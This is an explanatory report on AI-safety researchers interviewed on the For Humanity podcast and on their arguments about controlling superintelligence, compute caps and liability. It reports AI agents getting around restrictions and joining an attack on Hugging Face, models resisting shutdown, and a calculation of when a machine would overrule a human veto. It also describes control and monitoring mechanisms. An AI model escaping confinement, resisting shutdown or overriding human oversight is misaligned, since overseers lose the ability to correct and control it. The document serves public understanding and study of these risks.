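# What AI Safety Researchers Argued on John Sherman's For Humanity Podcast

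## The podcast, its host and its researcher guests

*For Humanity* is an American podcast of long interviews about the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. John Sherman, a former television journalist, released the first episode on 30 October 2023 and has hosted the show since. The first researcher he interviewed was Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who has returned twice. Later guests include Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and people who run organisations that test AI systems or campaign for limits on them. Most of these researchers think the danger is real, but they disagree about how probable the worst outcome is, how much time remains and whether people could ever control an AI system more capable than themselves.

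### How the show began

Sherman became known in television news, where he won a Peabody Award at 29, an Alfred I. duPont-Columbia Award and a national Emmy. He then opened Storyfarm, a production company where he is partner and chief executive. Much of this comes from a profile in Brockel Press (2023), which a friend of his wrote in the week of the launch, so its praise is less reliable. The awards also appear in a later press release from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit.

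Sherman told his friend that the idea went back to March 2023. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and he came across a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on AI safety for more than twenty years. Yudkowsky argued that building superhuman AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Sherman, who describes himself as "an optimist to my core and a lover of technology", said that no other article had changed his view of the future so much.

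Sherman made the show only about the risk of extinction from AI, and meant it for listeners with no technical background. The notes for the first episode, "Please Look Up" (October 2023), describe *For Humanity* as the AI safety podcast "for regular people". By December 2023 the notes also carried a disclaimer that the podcast was "not journalism", but not opinion either. In 2024 Sherman added that it was a long public service announcement. That description is fair, since he interviews researchers as someone who already accepts their central warning, and in December 2024 he went to Washington with the campaign group Pause AI to lobby congressional staff.

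The podcast has become less strictly about extinction over time. In 2026 Sherman talked to a woman who calls ChatGPT her husband and to a Virginia campaigner who has fought data centres for twelve years. The feed's general description still includes the phrase "solely about the threat of human extinction".

### The terms the guests use

**Artificial general intelligence** (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. A chess program, by contrast, can beat any human at chess but is useless at other tasks. There is no agreed test for AGI, so researchers who give different dates for it may partly be disagreeing about what the term means.

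**Superintelligence** means AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment that the leading AI companies set out to build AI that "can exceed us in all mental tasks", not chatbots. In his notes, Sherman usually writes of extinction "from AGI", but the arguments for extinction mostly concern superintelligence. AGI could lead to superintelligence because an AI that matches human researchers could help build its own successor.

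**Alignment** is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the values that people intend. Developers train a modern system by adjusting it repeatedly until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and a system can score well for reasons they never wanted. Controllability, a separate property, is whether people can reliably direct, correct or stop a system, whatever its goals. In principle a badly aligned system could still be controllable, and some of Sherman's guests have based research programmes on that possibility.

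**Interpretability** research tries to work out what happens inside an AI model. A language model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and inspecting them does not by itself explain why the model gave a particular answer. In the trailer for the first episode, Sherman named alignment and interpretability as the two biggest unsolved problems in AI safety. The notes for "The Interpretability Problem" (November 2023) went further, claiming that "no one has any clue" how current systems work inside. That was too strong even then, since researchers had already traced a few simple mechanisms in small models.

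**P(doom)** is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Nobody can calculate it from past cases, because there are none, and people differ over which outcomes count and over what period. In a debate that Sherman hosted in September 2024, Liron Shapira, a technology executive who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, put his figure at 50%, while Yampolskiy put his at 99.999%. Sherman started at 75%. In April 2026, in *For Humanity*'s "The Filmmaker Who Sat Across From Sam Altman", he gave 75–80% over two to five years.

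### The researchers who came on

The show began without interviews. Sherman built the second and third episodes around alignment and interpretability, and the notes for the third list Yudkowsky, Connor Leahy, the physicist Max Tegmark and "many more". That episode is 28 minutes long, too short for so many conversations, so it presumably used recorded clips. In the sixth episode, Sherman played and commented on clips from a public debate in Toronto, where Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that AI is an extinction risk and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it is not. A name in the early notes therefore doesn't prove that the person spoke to Sherman.

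Interviews with researchers began with Yampolskiy in the fourth and fifth episodes. The table lists the main researcher guests in order of first appearance.

| Date | Guest | Role at the time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 (two parts); September 2024; September 2026 | Roman Yampolskiy | Director of the Cyber Security Lab, University of Louisville | In 2023, public indifference and the roots of scepticism about AI risk; in 2024, "AI P-Doom Debate: 50% vs 99.999%" with Shapira |
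| September 2024 | Buck Shlegeris | Chief executive of Redwood Research, a nonprofit working on technical AI risk | "Can AI Be Controlled?": controlling models before anyone has solved alignment, and what a company should do if it catches a model scheming |
| November 2024 | Connor Leahy | Chief executive of Conjecture, an AI safety company | "Helping People Understand AI Risk" |
| March 2025 | Anthony Aguirre | Executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk | "Keep The Future Human": four measures he considers essential |
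| June 2025 | Cameron Berg | Research scientist at AE Studio | "Is AI Alive?": whether language models show signs of subjective experience |
| October 2025 | Stuart Russell | Professor of computer science, co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* | Loss of control, regulation, liability and provable safety |
| February 2026 | David Krueger | AI professor, founder of the nonprofit Evitable | "We're Racing Toward AI We Can't Control": the race to superintelligence, treaties, job loss |
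| About June 2026 | Jeffrey Ladish | Head of Palisade Research, formerly at the AI company Anthropic | "The fear inside the AI labs is real": the mood among AI engineers, and models that resist shutdown |

Sherman has also interviewed Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the history of ideas about human extinction; Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden; and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety. Two more guests, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founded Gladstone AI, a company that wrote a report on AI and national security for the US State Department.

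Researchers are a minority of Sherman's guests. He has given whole episodes to a group of mothers, a seventh grader, an actor, a child psychologist, hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind's London office, a member of Congress and a former tobacco lobbyist. Some guests work on AI but don't share his alarm. Jad Tarifi, who appeared in February 2025, runs a company that hopes to see trillions of AGI-driven robots by 2035. Daniel Faggella, who appeared in September 2024, wants people to discuss how AI could become a worthy successor to humanity. But Sherman chose most of his researcher guests from among those who share his concern, so their agreement doesn't show how common their views are in the field.

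### Money and institutions

In its first eighteen months the show depended on Sherman's company, Storyfarm, and on gifts from listeners. Storyfarm's video account hosted the weekly community meetings, and the show's notes from 2024 include requests for PayPal donations. In November 2024 Sherman introduced monthly subscriptions of $10 to $100, and within a few weeks he added one at $1. In March 2025, when Aguirre came on the show to promote a campaign, Sherman asked him why the Future of Life Institute had not spent a cryptocurrency donation of more than $650 million. He then asked for $10 million of it for media projects that he would direct, and predicted that within six months he could make extinction risk "dinner table conversation on every street in America".

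In *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, the Center for AI Safety announced that Sherman would be its national spokesperson and launch a network of podcasts on AI risk, drawing on humour and parental instinct to reach people outside academic and policy circles. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, welcomed the appointment. Sherman used his new title in the *For Humanity* notes for "Kevin Roose Talks AI Risk", dated 12 May 2025, which contain no appeal for donations.

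Sherman must have left the job, or been about to leave, between 12 May and early June. On 4 June a jobs site advertised the same post, the Center for AI Safety's *Director of Public Engagement* (2025). The notes for Berg's episode, a day later, describe Sherman only as a journalist and "AI-risk communicator". The donation links are back, and Sherman announces a newly funded nonprofit.

The reason is less certain. In *dirk's quick takes*, dirk, a user of an effective altruism forum, relays a tweet in which Shapira reported that the Center had fired Sherman. By this account, the cause was Sherman's remark that members of the public would try to destroy AI labs if they understood how large the risk was. The account is second-hand, and Shapira is a regular guest and ally of Sherman's, but two things make it credible. One commenter in the thread had read a tweet from the Center and took it to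 mean either that the Center was bowing to public pressure or that it considered such remarks grounds for dismissal. And in the 5 June episode, Sherman made a point of saying that violence is never acceptable, as one would expect if he were answering criticism of the remark. Some commenters thought the remark irresponsible because an unstable listener might act on it, while dirk replied that Sherman had not called for violence.

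Sherman continued with the plan for a podcast network after his job at the Center ended. In July 2025 he gave listeners a first look at the AI Risk Network, with five shows including *For Humanity*. GuardRailNow, a tax-exempt nonprofit in Baltimore that raises money for its podcasts and videos, backs the network. The break with the Center was not complete, as the show notes still linked to a campaign page on its website in August and September 2025. The Center for AI Safety (2026) announced in June 2026 that it had appointed Rochelle Nadhiri as its new Head of Public Engagement.

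### What the written record holds

The interviews run for an hour or more, but the show's written notes on them vary in detail. Most episodes before 2026 have a few sentences and a list of topics. The notes for the second part of the Yampolskiy interview (November 2023) mention "the drastic step the federal government could take" to slow the large AI companies, without naming it. Leahy talked to Sherman for well over two hours in November 2024, and the notes for that episode list his name, his job and the minute the interview starts, followed by donation links.

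The show, not the guest, writes these notes, which matters most when a title looks like a quotation. The title of Russell's episode (October 2025) quotes him as saying that the head of an AI company told him a Chernobyl-level AI event "Might Be Our Only Hope". In the text below it, the same executive calls such a disaster his "best hope" for a good future. "Only hope" is much bleaker than "best hope", and the show got the remark secondhand, through Russell, from an unnamed executive.

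Sherman's recurring claim about how soon AI could kill everyone also needs care. In October 2023 his notes said that the makers of AI openly admit their work could do so "in as soon as 2-10 years". Two weeks later the notes gave two years. From 2024 they link to a 22-word statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023 and several company heads signed. The statement calls for the world to treat the risk as a priority but gives no date.

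The notes for the 2026 episodes are much fuller. Those for Ladish's episode run to several pages, describe each of his experiments and mark which opinions are his. They are still an interested party's summary, but readers can use them to compare what Ladish told Sherman with what his organisation has published. For the early interviews, a guest's books and papers are often the only detailed written source. They show what the guest believed, but not whether he put it to Sherman in the same way.

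The number of entries in the podcast's feed is also a misleading count of its episodes. In early May 2026, when "She Spent 12 Years Fighting Amazon" came out as number 84, the feed held 123 entries. Much of the difference consists of trailers, which Sherman released as separate entries a few days before many early episodes. By October, the feed held 141 entries.

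## Roman Yampolskiy's case that superintelligence cannot be controlled

Roman Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence is impossible. He compares it to building a perpetual motion machine, while most researchers who worry about AI treat control as an engineering problem that nobody has solved yet. In September 2026 he told Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, that he had worked on AI safety for almost a decade before he reached this view.

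Yampolskiy's first *For Humanity* interview, in November 2023, was largely about how people react to the risk. According to the show's notes, Sherman asked why ordinary people aren't more upset, how staff at AI companies go back to work each day, how parents should talk to their children about extinction, and what follows if the worried researchers are "just somehow wrong". The notes don't include the answers, but Yampolskiy sets out his argument in his papers and his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. In September 2024 he returned to debate Liron Shapira over how likely extinction is. By September 2026 he was proposing to keep building narrow AI tools and ban general superintelligence permanently.

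### From explanation to control

Yampolskiy (2020) begins *On Controllability of AI* with the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they put resources into solving it, yet he found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people can control a superior intelligence. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He writes that a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, by contrast, is fully controllable because a person can check its source code.

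Yampolskiy's argument begins with the difficulty of explaining how a neural network makes decisions. He told Hagens that a researcher may find one number in a network that responds to faces and still not know how the whole network reaches a decision. Without that knowledge, it is hard to predict what the network will do in a new situation.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy gives a further reason that prediction fails. The engineers who built Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which move it would make on a given turn. He allows that statistical forecasts can still beat chance. This is a significant concession, because safety depends mostly on forecasts about what a system will never do, and Deep Blue's engineers could make forecasts of that sort. They could be sure that it would play legal chess and play it well. Yampolskiy answers that such forecasts are weakest for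 a superintelligence in an unfamiliar domain.

Verification depends on prediction, because testers have to know what to test for. They can list the likely mistakes of a flight-booking program, such as choosing a flight that leaves after the date the traveller needs to arrive, but nobody could write that list for a system that invents new physics.

So any control over such a system would be partial, and Yampolskiy holds that there is no partial safety when extinction is possible. The best people can hope for is "safer AI".

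This last step is the weakest. People manage many things they can't explain or fully predict, including one another. Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy note in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) that the proof of uncontrollability covers any sufficiently complex agent under explicit control, including humans. Yampolskiy accepts the comparison. He told Hagens that nobody has ever made a safe human, but that a group can restrain one person because humans have roughly equal power and intelligence. A superintelligence would end that equality. The case for danger therefore depends much more on the gap in ability than on the impossibility proofs.

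### The regress of verifiers

A verifier is anything that checks a proof step by step, such as a mathematician, a computer program, or a research community. Suppose a company uses a program to check a proof that its AI system is safe. That program may contain a bug, so another program or person must check it, and that verifier can also be wrong. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, observes that the chain typically ends with a single human, whose own workings nobody can verify. Having a program check itself does not solve this problem, because a bug could make it certify its own correctness.

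Each extra check still helps. If three independent checkers each miss one faulty proof in a hundred, only one faulty proof in a million gets past all of them. Yampolskiy grants this, and writes that probabilistic methods should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". The regress rules out only certainty. It applies equally to the calculations behind bridges, which people use without being certain they are safe.

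In the same paper he suggests that the more capable a system is, the less likely it is that anyone can predict, control or verify it. He draws an analogy to the trade-off between position and momentum in quantum mechanics but does not give a proof.

### The perpetual safety machine in numbers

Yampolskiy argues that very high assurance isn't enough because a superintelligence would have to stay safe forever. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from 2024, he calls this a "perpetual safety machine". Developers would have to write the most complex software ever without bugs on the first try, and it would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more. Extinction would leave no second chance, whereas the victim of an ordinary hack can get a new password and credit card.

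A simple calculation illustrates the idea, using figures that are not estimates of any real system. If p is the chance that a single decision is a fatal error and n is the number of decisions, the chance of no fatal error is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. With p at one in a billion, the chance of no fatal error is about 37% after a billion decisions, about 14% after two billion, and less than one in 20,000 after ten billion.

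The calculation assumes that the risk per decision never changes, that errors are independent and that nobody can recover from one. The result depends heavily on these assumptions and on the level of risk. If the risk is one in a trillion per decision, a billion decisions are 99.9% likely to pass without a fatal error. If the risk starts at one in a billion but halves with every further billion decisions, the chance of lasting forever is about 14% instead of zero. Errors that cluster also leave a better chance of avoiding any error than independent errors with the same average rate. And safety engineers usually add backups so that a single fault doesn't kill anyone, rather than trying to eliminate every fault.

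Yampolskiy expects self-modification and malicious users to keep introducing new risks, and he doesn't think people could recover from a mistake made by a system far more intelligent than they are. Fridman objected that an unintended output is a long way from the destruction of civilisation. Yampolskiy replied that the damage grows with the system's capability. That is a good reason to expect worse accidents from more powerful systems, but it doesn't show that every bug in a superintelligence would be fatal.

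### Theorems about arbitrary programs

Yampolskiy also relies on Rice's theorem, which establishes that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. If a perfect safety checker existed, someone could write an AI that runs the checker on its own code, then misbehaves if the checker approves it and behaves well if the checker rejects it. The checker would be wrong either way, so a perfect one cannot exist.

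Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept this proof and cite the survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, but they argue that engineers don't have to certify the arbitrary programs the theorem concerns. Engineers can start from components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. Melo and colleagues give the example of an ordinary neural network that always stops and takes an input of fixed size. With L bits of input there are 2^L possible inputs, so a tester could in principle try them all, though for 100 bits that is already more than 10^30. A method that takes less computation is to add a "judge", a program that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one.

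Melo and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to write the judge, which means turning human values into code. They also acknowledge that the guarantee covers one output at a time and can fail when the network runs in a loop, as an AI agent does, unless the designers force the loop to end.

Yampolskiy told Hagens in 2026 that he had met no real counterargument. Melo and colleagues had published one in 2024, and it is correct about what the theorem covers. The best reply on Yampolskiy's side is Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). Gumbau Mezquita concedes that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment, but argues that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether a safe one will still be safe after it next modifies itself. A second AI could supervise the first, but it would have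 to be general to audit a general AI, so it would need verifying too. On this argument, only a narrow system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be given a lasting safety certificate.

This result, too, is about every possible case. Developers could allow only modifications that come with a proof of safety and refuse the rest, including many harmless ones. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. That may be right, but then the question is whether a restricted system would be useful enough for companies to prefer it, and mathematics can't settle that. Russell believes that provably safe AI is possible. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, which a single counterexample would refute.

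### What 99.999% means beside 50%

The gaps between the three estimates in the 2024 debate are easier to see as odds. Shapira's 50% is 1 to 1, Sherman's 75% is 3 to 1, and Yampolskiy's 99.999% is 99,999 to 1. To move from Shapira's position to Yampolskiy's, a person would need evidence about 100,000 times more likely in a world headed for extinction than in one that isn't. That is equivalent to about seventeen independent findings that each double the odds.

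But the two men were probably not estimating the same thing. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a forum post by someone who had debated Shapira live, puts Shapira's estimate at a roughly 50% chance that advanced AI kills all of humanity "within our lifetimes". Yampolskiy's figure has no such deadline. When Hagens asked about his 99%, he said that it "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", and that the individual nines don't measure anything. He was describing what happens *if* someone builds a superintelligence, whereas Shapira's figure also has to allow for the chance that nobody does so in time. If that chance is one half, Yampolskiy's near-certainty would produce almost exactly Shapira's 50%. Yampolskiy also campaigns for a ban, so he presumably doesn't think extinction is 99.999% likely whatever people do.

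Even as a conditional estimate, 99.999% is too high, because the argument behind it could be wrong. If the risk would be 50% in that case, the chance of a flaw in the argument would have to be no more than one in 50,000 to keep the total at 99.999%. In his paper on verifiers, Yampolskiy repeats an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, and he ends by admitting that his argument is not guaranteed to be correct, "but probably is". That is a reasonable answer to Sherman's question from 2023, and it supports an estimate well below 99.999%.

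Shapira's 50% isn't a measurement either. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that the theory of subjective probability requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests more bluntly that people simply make up a number. The person who debated Shapira went from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year, a large change for an estimate given to two decimal places. Still, 50% is easier to defend, since it allows for a ban, technical obstacles and mistakes in the argument.

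In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) calls most of the scenarios behind such figures "preposterous" and says that bets should be about verifiable predictions. A bet on extinction can hardly meet that test, since nobody would be left to collect. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) criticizes a forecast in which a superintelligence cures most diseases and then kills nearly everyone in 2030. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduces an interview with Pinker by asking where the precise-sounding odds come from.

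Yampolskiy declines to describe how a superintelligence would kill everyone, so ridiculing particular scenarios does little to weaken his case. He told Fridman that anyone who asks for one is really asking how Yampolskiy himself would do it. Squirrels planning to kill humans would never think of the methods that humans can. The reply is fair, but it leaves critics with no specific scenario to check.

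### Alignment, interpretability and the 2026 incident

Yampolskiy told Sherman in September 2026 that alignment is "not even a well-defined concept". Some people hope alignment research will make control unnecessary, since a system with good values wouldn't need restraining. According to the episode notes, Yampolskiy asked whose values the system should have and what happens when they change. A system that is aligned today could meet another agent or learn something new, and then drop its original values. He had once proposed getting around human disagreement by giving each person a private virtual universe, so that an AI would have to satisfy only one person at a time. His objection to alignment is strong against any plan to encode a complete human morality, but weaker against a modest aim that most people share, such as not killing everyone.

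Yampolskiy calls the lack of progress in interpretability lucky, because an AI that could read its own workings as ordinary code might improve itself much faster. "Luckily they're a black box to themselves as well," he said. Yet he begins his case for uncontrollability by complaining that nobody can explain these systems. The two positions are compatible, since the same knowledge could help both people and the AI, but together they mean that he wouldn't consider either success or failure in interpretability good news.

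The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around its restrictions, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yampolskiy, who had published a paper in 2012 on why a capable AI might not stay in a confined environment, told Sherman that he could now call the idea "experimentally verified".

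Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and teaches at Stanford, doesn't share Yampolskiy's alarm. When Lehmann (2026) interviewed him that October for *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Kaplan called the fear that AI will rise up and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". He takes agents more seriously than chatbots, and he wants the public to worry about nearer problems such as cybersecurity. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames OpenAI for running reckless experiments with a relatively common technology.

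The incident supports the 2012 paper's claim that confinement can fail. It is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence cannot be controlled, because one company's carelessness would also explain the failure, and the agents were far from superintelligent.

Yampolskiy expects people to lose control gradually, as they hand their computers and bank accounts over to AI agents, rather than through a dramatic escape.

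### Tools, agents and a treaty

The word "AI" now covers both a program that removes noise from a recording and a hypothetical superintelligence, so people who argue about "AI" may not be discussing the same thing. Yampolskiy wants to call narrow systems that people can verify *tools*, and general systems smarter than people *agents*. He thinks companies should keep building tools and governments should ban general superintelligent agents. His favourite tool is protein structure prediction, which was part of the work behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He does not object to data centres, as long as nobody uses them to build what he calls a "replacement for humanity".

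Sherman objected that narrow tools can become general as they improve. Yampolskiy conceded this but said the change would be easier to notice in a narrow system. He said that if his self-driving car began to play chess and talk philosophy, he could detect it and go back to an earlier version. He called this approach imperfect but said it gives us more time.

The example is an easy case, because anyone would notice a car that talks philosophy. A tool for biology or computer security might acquire a dangerous skill close to its intended job, where testers would find it harder to spot. Yampolskiy's two categories also leave out current chatbots, which are general but not smarter than people at everything. His own verifier argument also implies that nobody can check even a narrow tool with certainty, so "verifiable" has to mean that testers can cover most of what a tool does and that its failures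 are survivable. The distinction is still useful, but it is a matter of degree.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objects more bluntly that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist," but governments can ban attempts to create it. Yampolskiy gave Hagens some idea of what that would involve. Developers would train each model for a single job, instead of training it on all available data to make it as capable as possible. A regulator could at least inspect for that, although much of the present industry would be in violation.

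Aguirre also wants limits on AGI. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, starting with the United States and China making such systems illegal to build anywhere. He told Sherman that Beijing would have a selfish reason to agree, because "the same superintelligence will kill them". He also pointed to a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "always under human control", though according to the notes, China's Foreign Ministry has described calls for restraint as "fearmongering". He cited the US decision in June to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models as proof that governments can act quickly. That decision didn't require a rival's agreement, but a treaty would require each country to trust, or verify, that the other wasn't secretly training a superintelligence.

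## Researchers who think the danger can still be averted

Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on superintelligence because he thinks nobody will ever control it. Stuart Russell, Anthony Aguirre, David Krueger and Jeffrey Ladish are also alarmed, but they are less certain that control is impossible, and they disagree about what people should do in the time left.

### Russell and the Chernobyl remark

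In October 2025 Russell told Sherman about the head of a large AI company who thought the best hope for a good future was a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster. He also told the story in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, where he explained that the executive doesn't expect governments to step in before such a disaster and thinks it would be even worse if they never stepped in.

Russell believes the companies can't stop by themselves. If a chief executive held back the next model until someone had solved the control problem, the company would lose business to competitors and the investors would fire him. Fortune (2026) reported that Russell thinks the head of every leading AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally". He told Noema that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both said they wanted to stop, provided everyone else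 did. Amodei's own proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), is more limited. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and he opposed a general pause.

A disaster might not work even as a warning shot. After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, Italy closed its nuclear plants while France kept building them. Governments also react to smaller shocks. In September 2026 a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher spread widely, and members of Congress responded with plans for AI "kill switches", a pause bill and a select committee. Jim VandeHei, co-founder of the news site Axios, told Sherman that he had never seen lawmakers so active on AI, though according to the episode's show notes he doubted this would lead to new laws that year. So the executive may still be right about binding rules.

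In an interview for Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell said that developers should have to prove their systems are safe and useful to people. An open letter on the subject asks only that AGI wait until there is a way to make it safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. Russell said the letter was not meant as a demand for a ban.

He admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes his advice to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. On that reading, a company would have to show that a risk is below a set number, not that it is zero. Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers rules out only certainty, so it does not rule out meeting this standard.

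### A machine that has a reason to ask

Russell also has a technical proposal. In the abstract of a lecture, *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*, he argues that Alan Turing was right to worry about machines taking control but wrong to think doom inevitable, because people could develop a new kind of AI that is provably beneficial. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) describes this kind of AI. Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off, because a robot that must fetch coffee can't do so once it is off. Russell would have the machine aim at whatever people actually prefer, start out uncertain what that is, and learn about it from their behavior.

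A small example shows why uncertainty helps. Suppose an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the machine's owner and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. If it first lets a well-informed person veto the action, the bad case is worth 0 instead of −10 and the expected value rises to 6, so the machine has no reason to disable the veto. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out the general version in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

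The gain from asking shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. At a probability of 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9, so even a small loss from waiting would make acting at once the better choice.

It also shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person answers wrongly in a fraction *e* of cases, the value of asking in the first example falls from 6 to 6 − 10*e*, which is less than 2 once *e* is above 0.4. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the machine should ask only if the person's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. A machine that is 95% sure would overrule a person who is wrong 10% of the time.

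That is awkward for a proposal about superintelligence, because such a system would usually know more than its overseer. Russell can reply that the question is what people want, and that they are the best source on that. This reply works for a choice between two holidays, but less well for a plan whose consequences only the machine understands, particularly if the machine also decides what the person learns about the plan. A machine that starts with a mistaken picture of human preferences could also become confident in the wrong answer and stop asking. And developers would have to build systems this way, whereas they train today's language models to produce outputs that score well.

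### Aguirre's limits on computing power

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes limiting the computing power that goes into AI, a plan that doesn't depend on anyone inventing a new kind of AI. He chose computing power because governments can measure it and because the chips are very hard to make. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them. The essay contains the four measures he discussed with Sherman in March 2025.

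He would first have developers report how much computation they use for every model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train or runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

The second measure sets hard caps of 10^27 FLOP on all the computation that goes into a model's output, including training, and 10^20 FLOP per second on the speed at which it runs. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP per second with roughly a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the speed cap equals about 100,000 of them. A cluster that size would reach the cap on total computation in 10^7 seconds, a little under four months. According to the appendix *Compute accounting technical details*, the total for a small model would include the computation for any larger model that helped to train it. This closes one obvious loophole but leaves another, because discarded trial models would not count.

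The third measure is strict liability, which Aguirre wants for any system that is at once highly autonomous, general and capable. At present, someone who sues a company usually has to show that it was at fault. Under strict liability, everyone responsible for the system would have to pay for the harm it does, even if they were not at fault. Executives could face personal and, in the worst cases, criminal penalties. A company could avoid this liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or safe.

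The last measure is tiered licensing based on the same three properties. A system strong in only one might need a safety case before release. One strong in all three would need official approval before training and a kill switch that nobody can remove. Any system above the caps would be illegal until countries agreed to lift them. Aguirre counted GPT-4 as strong only in generality. The coding agents that Ladish described to Sherman fifteen months later are probably strong in all three, so a law passed now would apply to products that companies already use.

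Some of the enforcement would be built into the chips. Each could carry a secret cryptographic key and stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. The regulator could also check a chip's location by timing its response. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. Bill Foster, a physicist and member of Congress who came on the show in December 2025, also hopes that checks on computing power could become a safety net, but he worries that anonymous, encrypted computing would let people or AI systems operate undetected.

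Aguirre acknowledges the caps' biggest weakness, which is that they will become outdated. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed the same trend, after five years a developer could match a 10^27 FLOP model with about 10^25, the level at which Aguirre only asks for a report, so the cap would have to keep falling. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, argues that as training runs grow, a fixed threshold applies to more and more models, so regulators must either cope with the number or raise the threshold. When Aguirre wrote, no system had reached 10^27 FLOP. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts the largest known training runs up to August 2026 and finds them still growing exponentially.

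A cap would also delay some of the benefits of AI. Aguirre expects narrow and human-level systems to provide most of the benefits, but accepts that cures for disease would take longer. He argues that waiting is still better, because almost everyone would eventually benefit and a mistake could be irreversible. People who die in the meantime of diseases that AI could have cured sooner would not benefit, so his argument holds only if the chance of catastrophe is large enough to outweigh their loss.

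### Krueger's doubts about research

Krueger has less faith in research, although it used to be his main answer. He led an AI alignment group at the University of Cambridge and helped set up the British government's institute for studying the risks of advanced AI. Since leaving the institute, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, he has called many of the field's methods "silly" and "BS" because he thinks they are inadequate for a problem of this scale.

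In February 2026 Krueger told Sherman that AI is a problem of governance and public awareness as well as a technical one. A working alignment method would not end the race between companies. A company that had fallen behind might skip the method because it was slow or expensive, and a research paper could not prevent that. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Krueger co-wrote with Jan Kulveit and others, describes a danger that remains even if every AI system does what its owner wants. It argues that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, people could gradually lose their influence.

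Krueger's nonprofit, Evitable, wants governments to end the race to superintelligence. But governments would need tests to tell dangerous systems from harmless ones, and those tests would have to come from the kind of research Krueger finds disappointing. Compute caps could be used instead of such tests, though perhaps only for a few years.

Peter Sparber, who once helped the tobacco industry defeat regulation, had attacked the other half of the plan on the show a month earlier. According to the notes on Play Podcasts, he argued that a rich industry can use money and delay to outlast laws and treaties, so campaigners should make unsafe AI bad for business through liability, investor pressure and outside standards. This is a stronger objection to a treaty than to the plans of Russell and Aguirre, who both want liability. But Sparber's approach also depends on legislation to make the companies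 liable.

### Ladish on the people inside the labs

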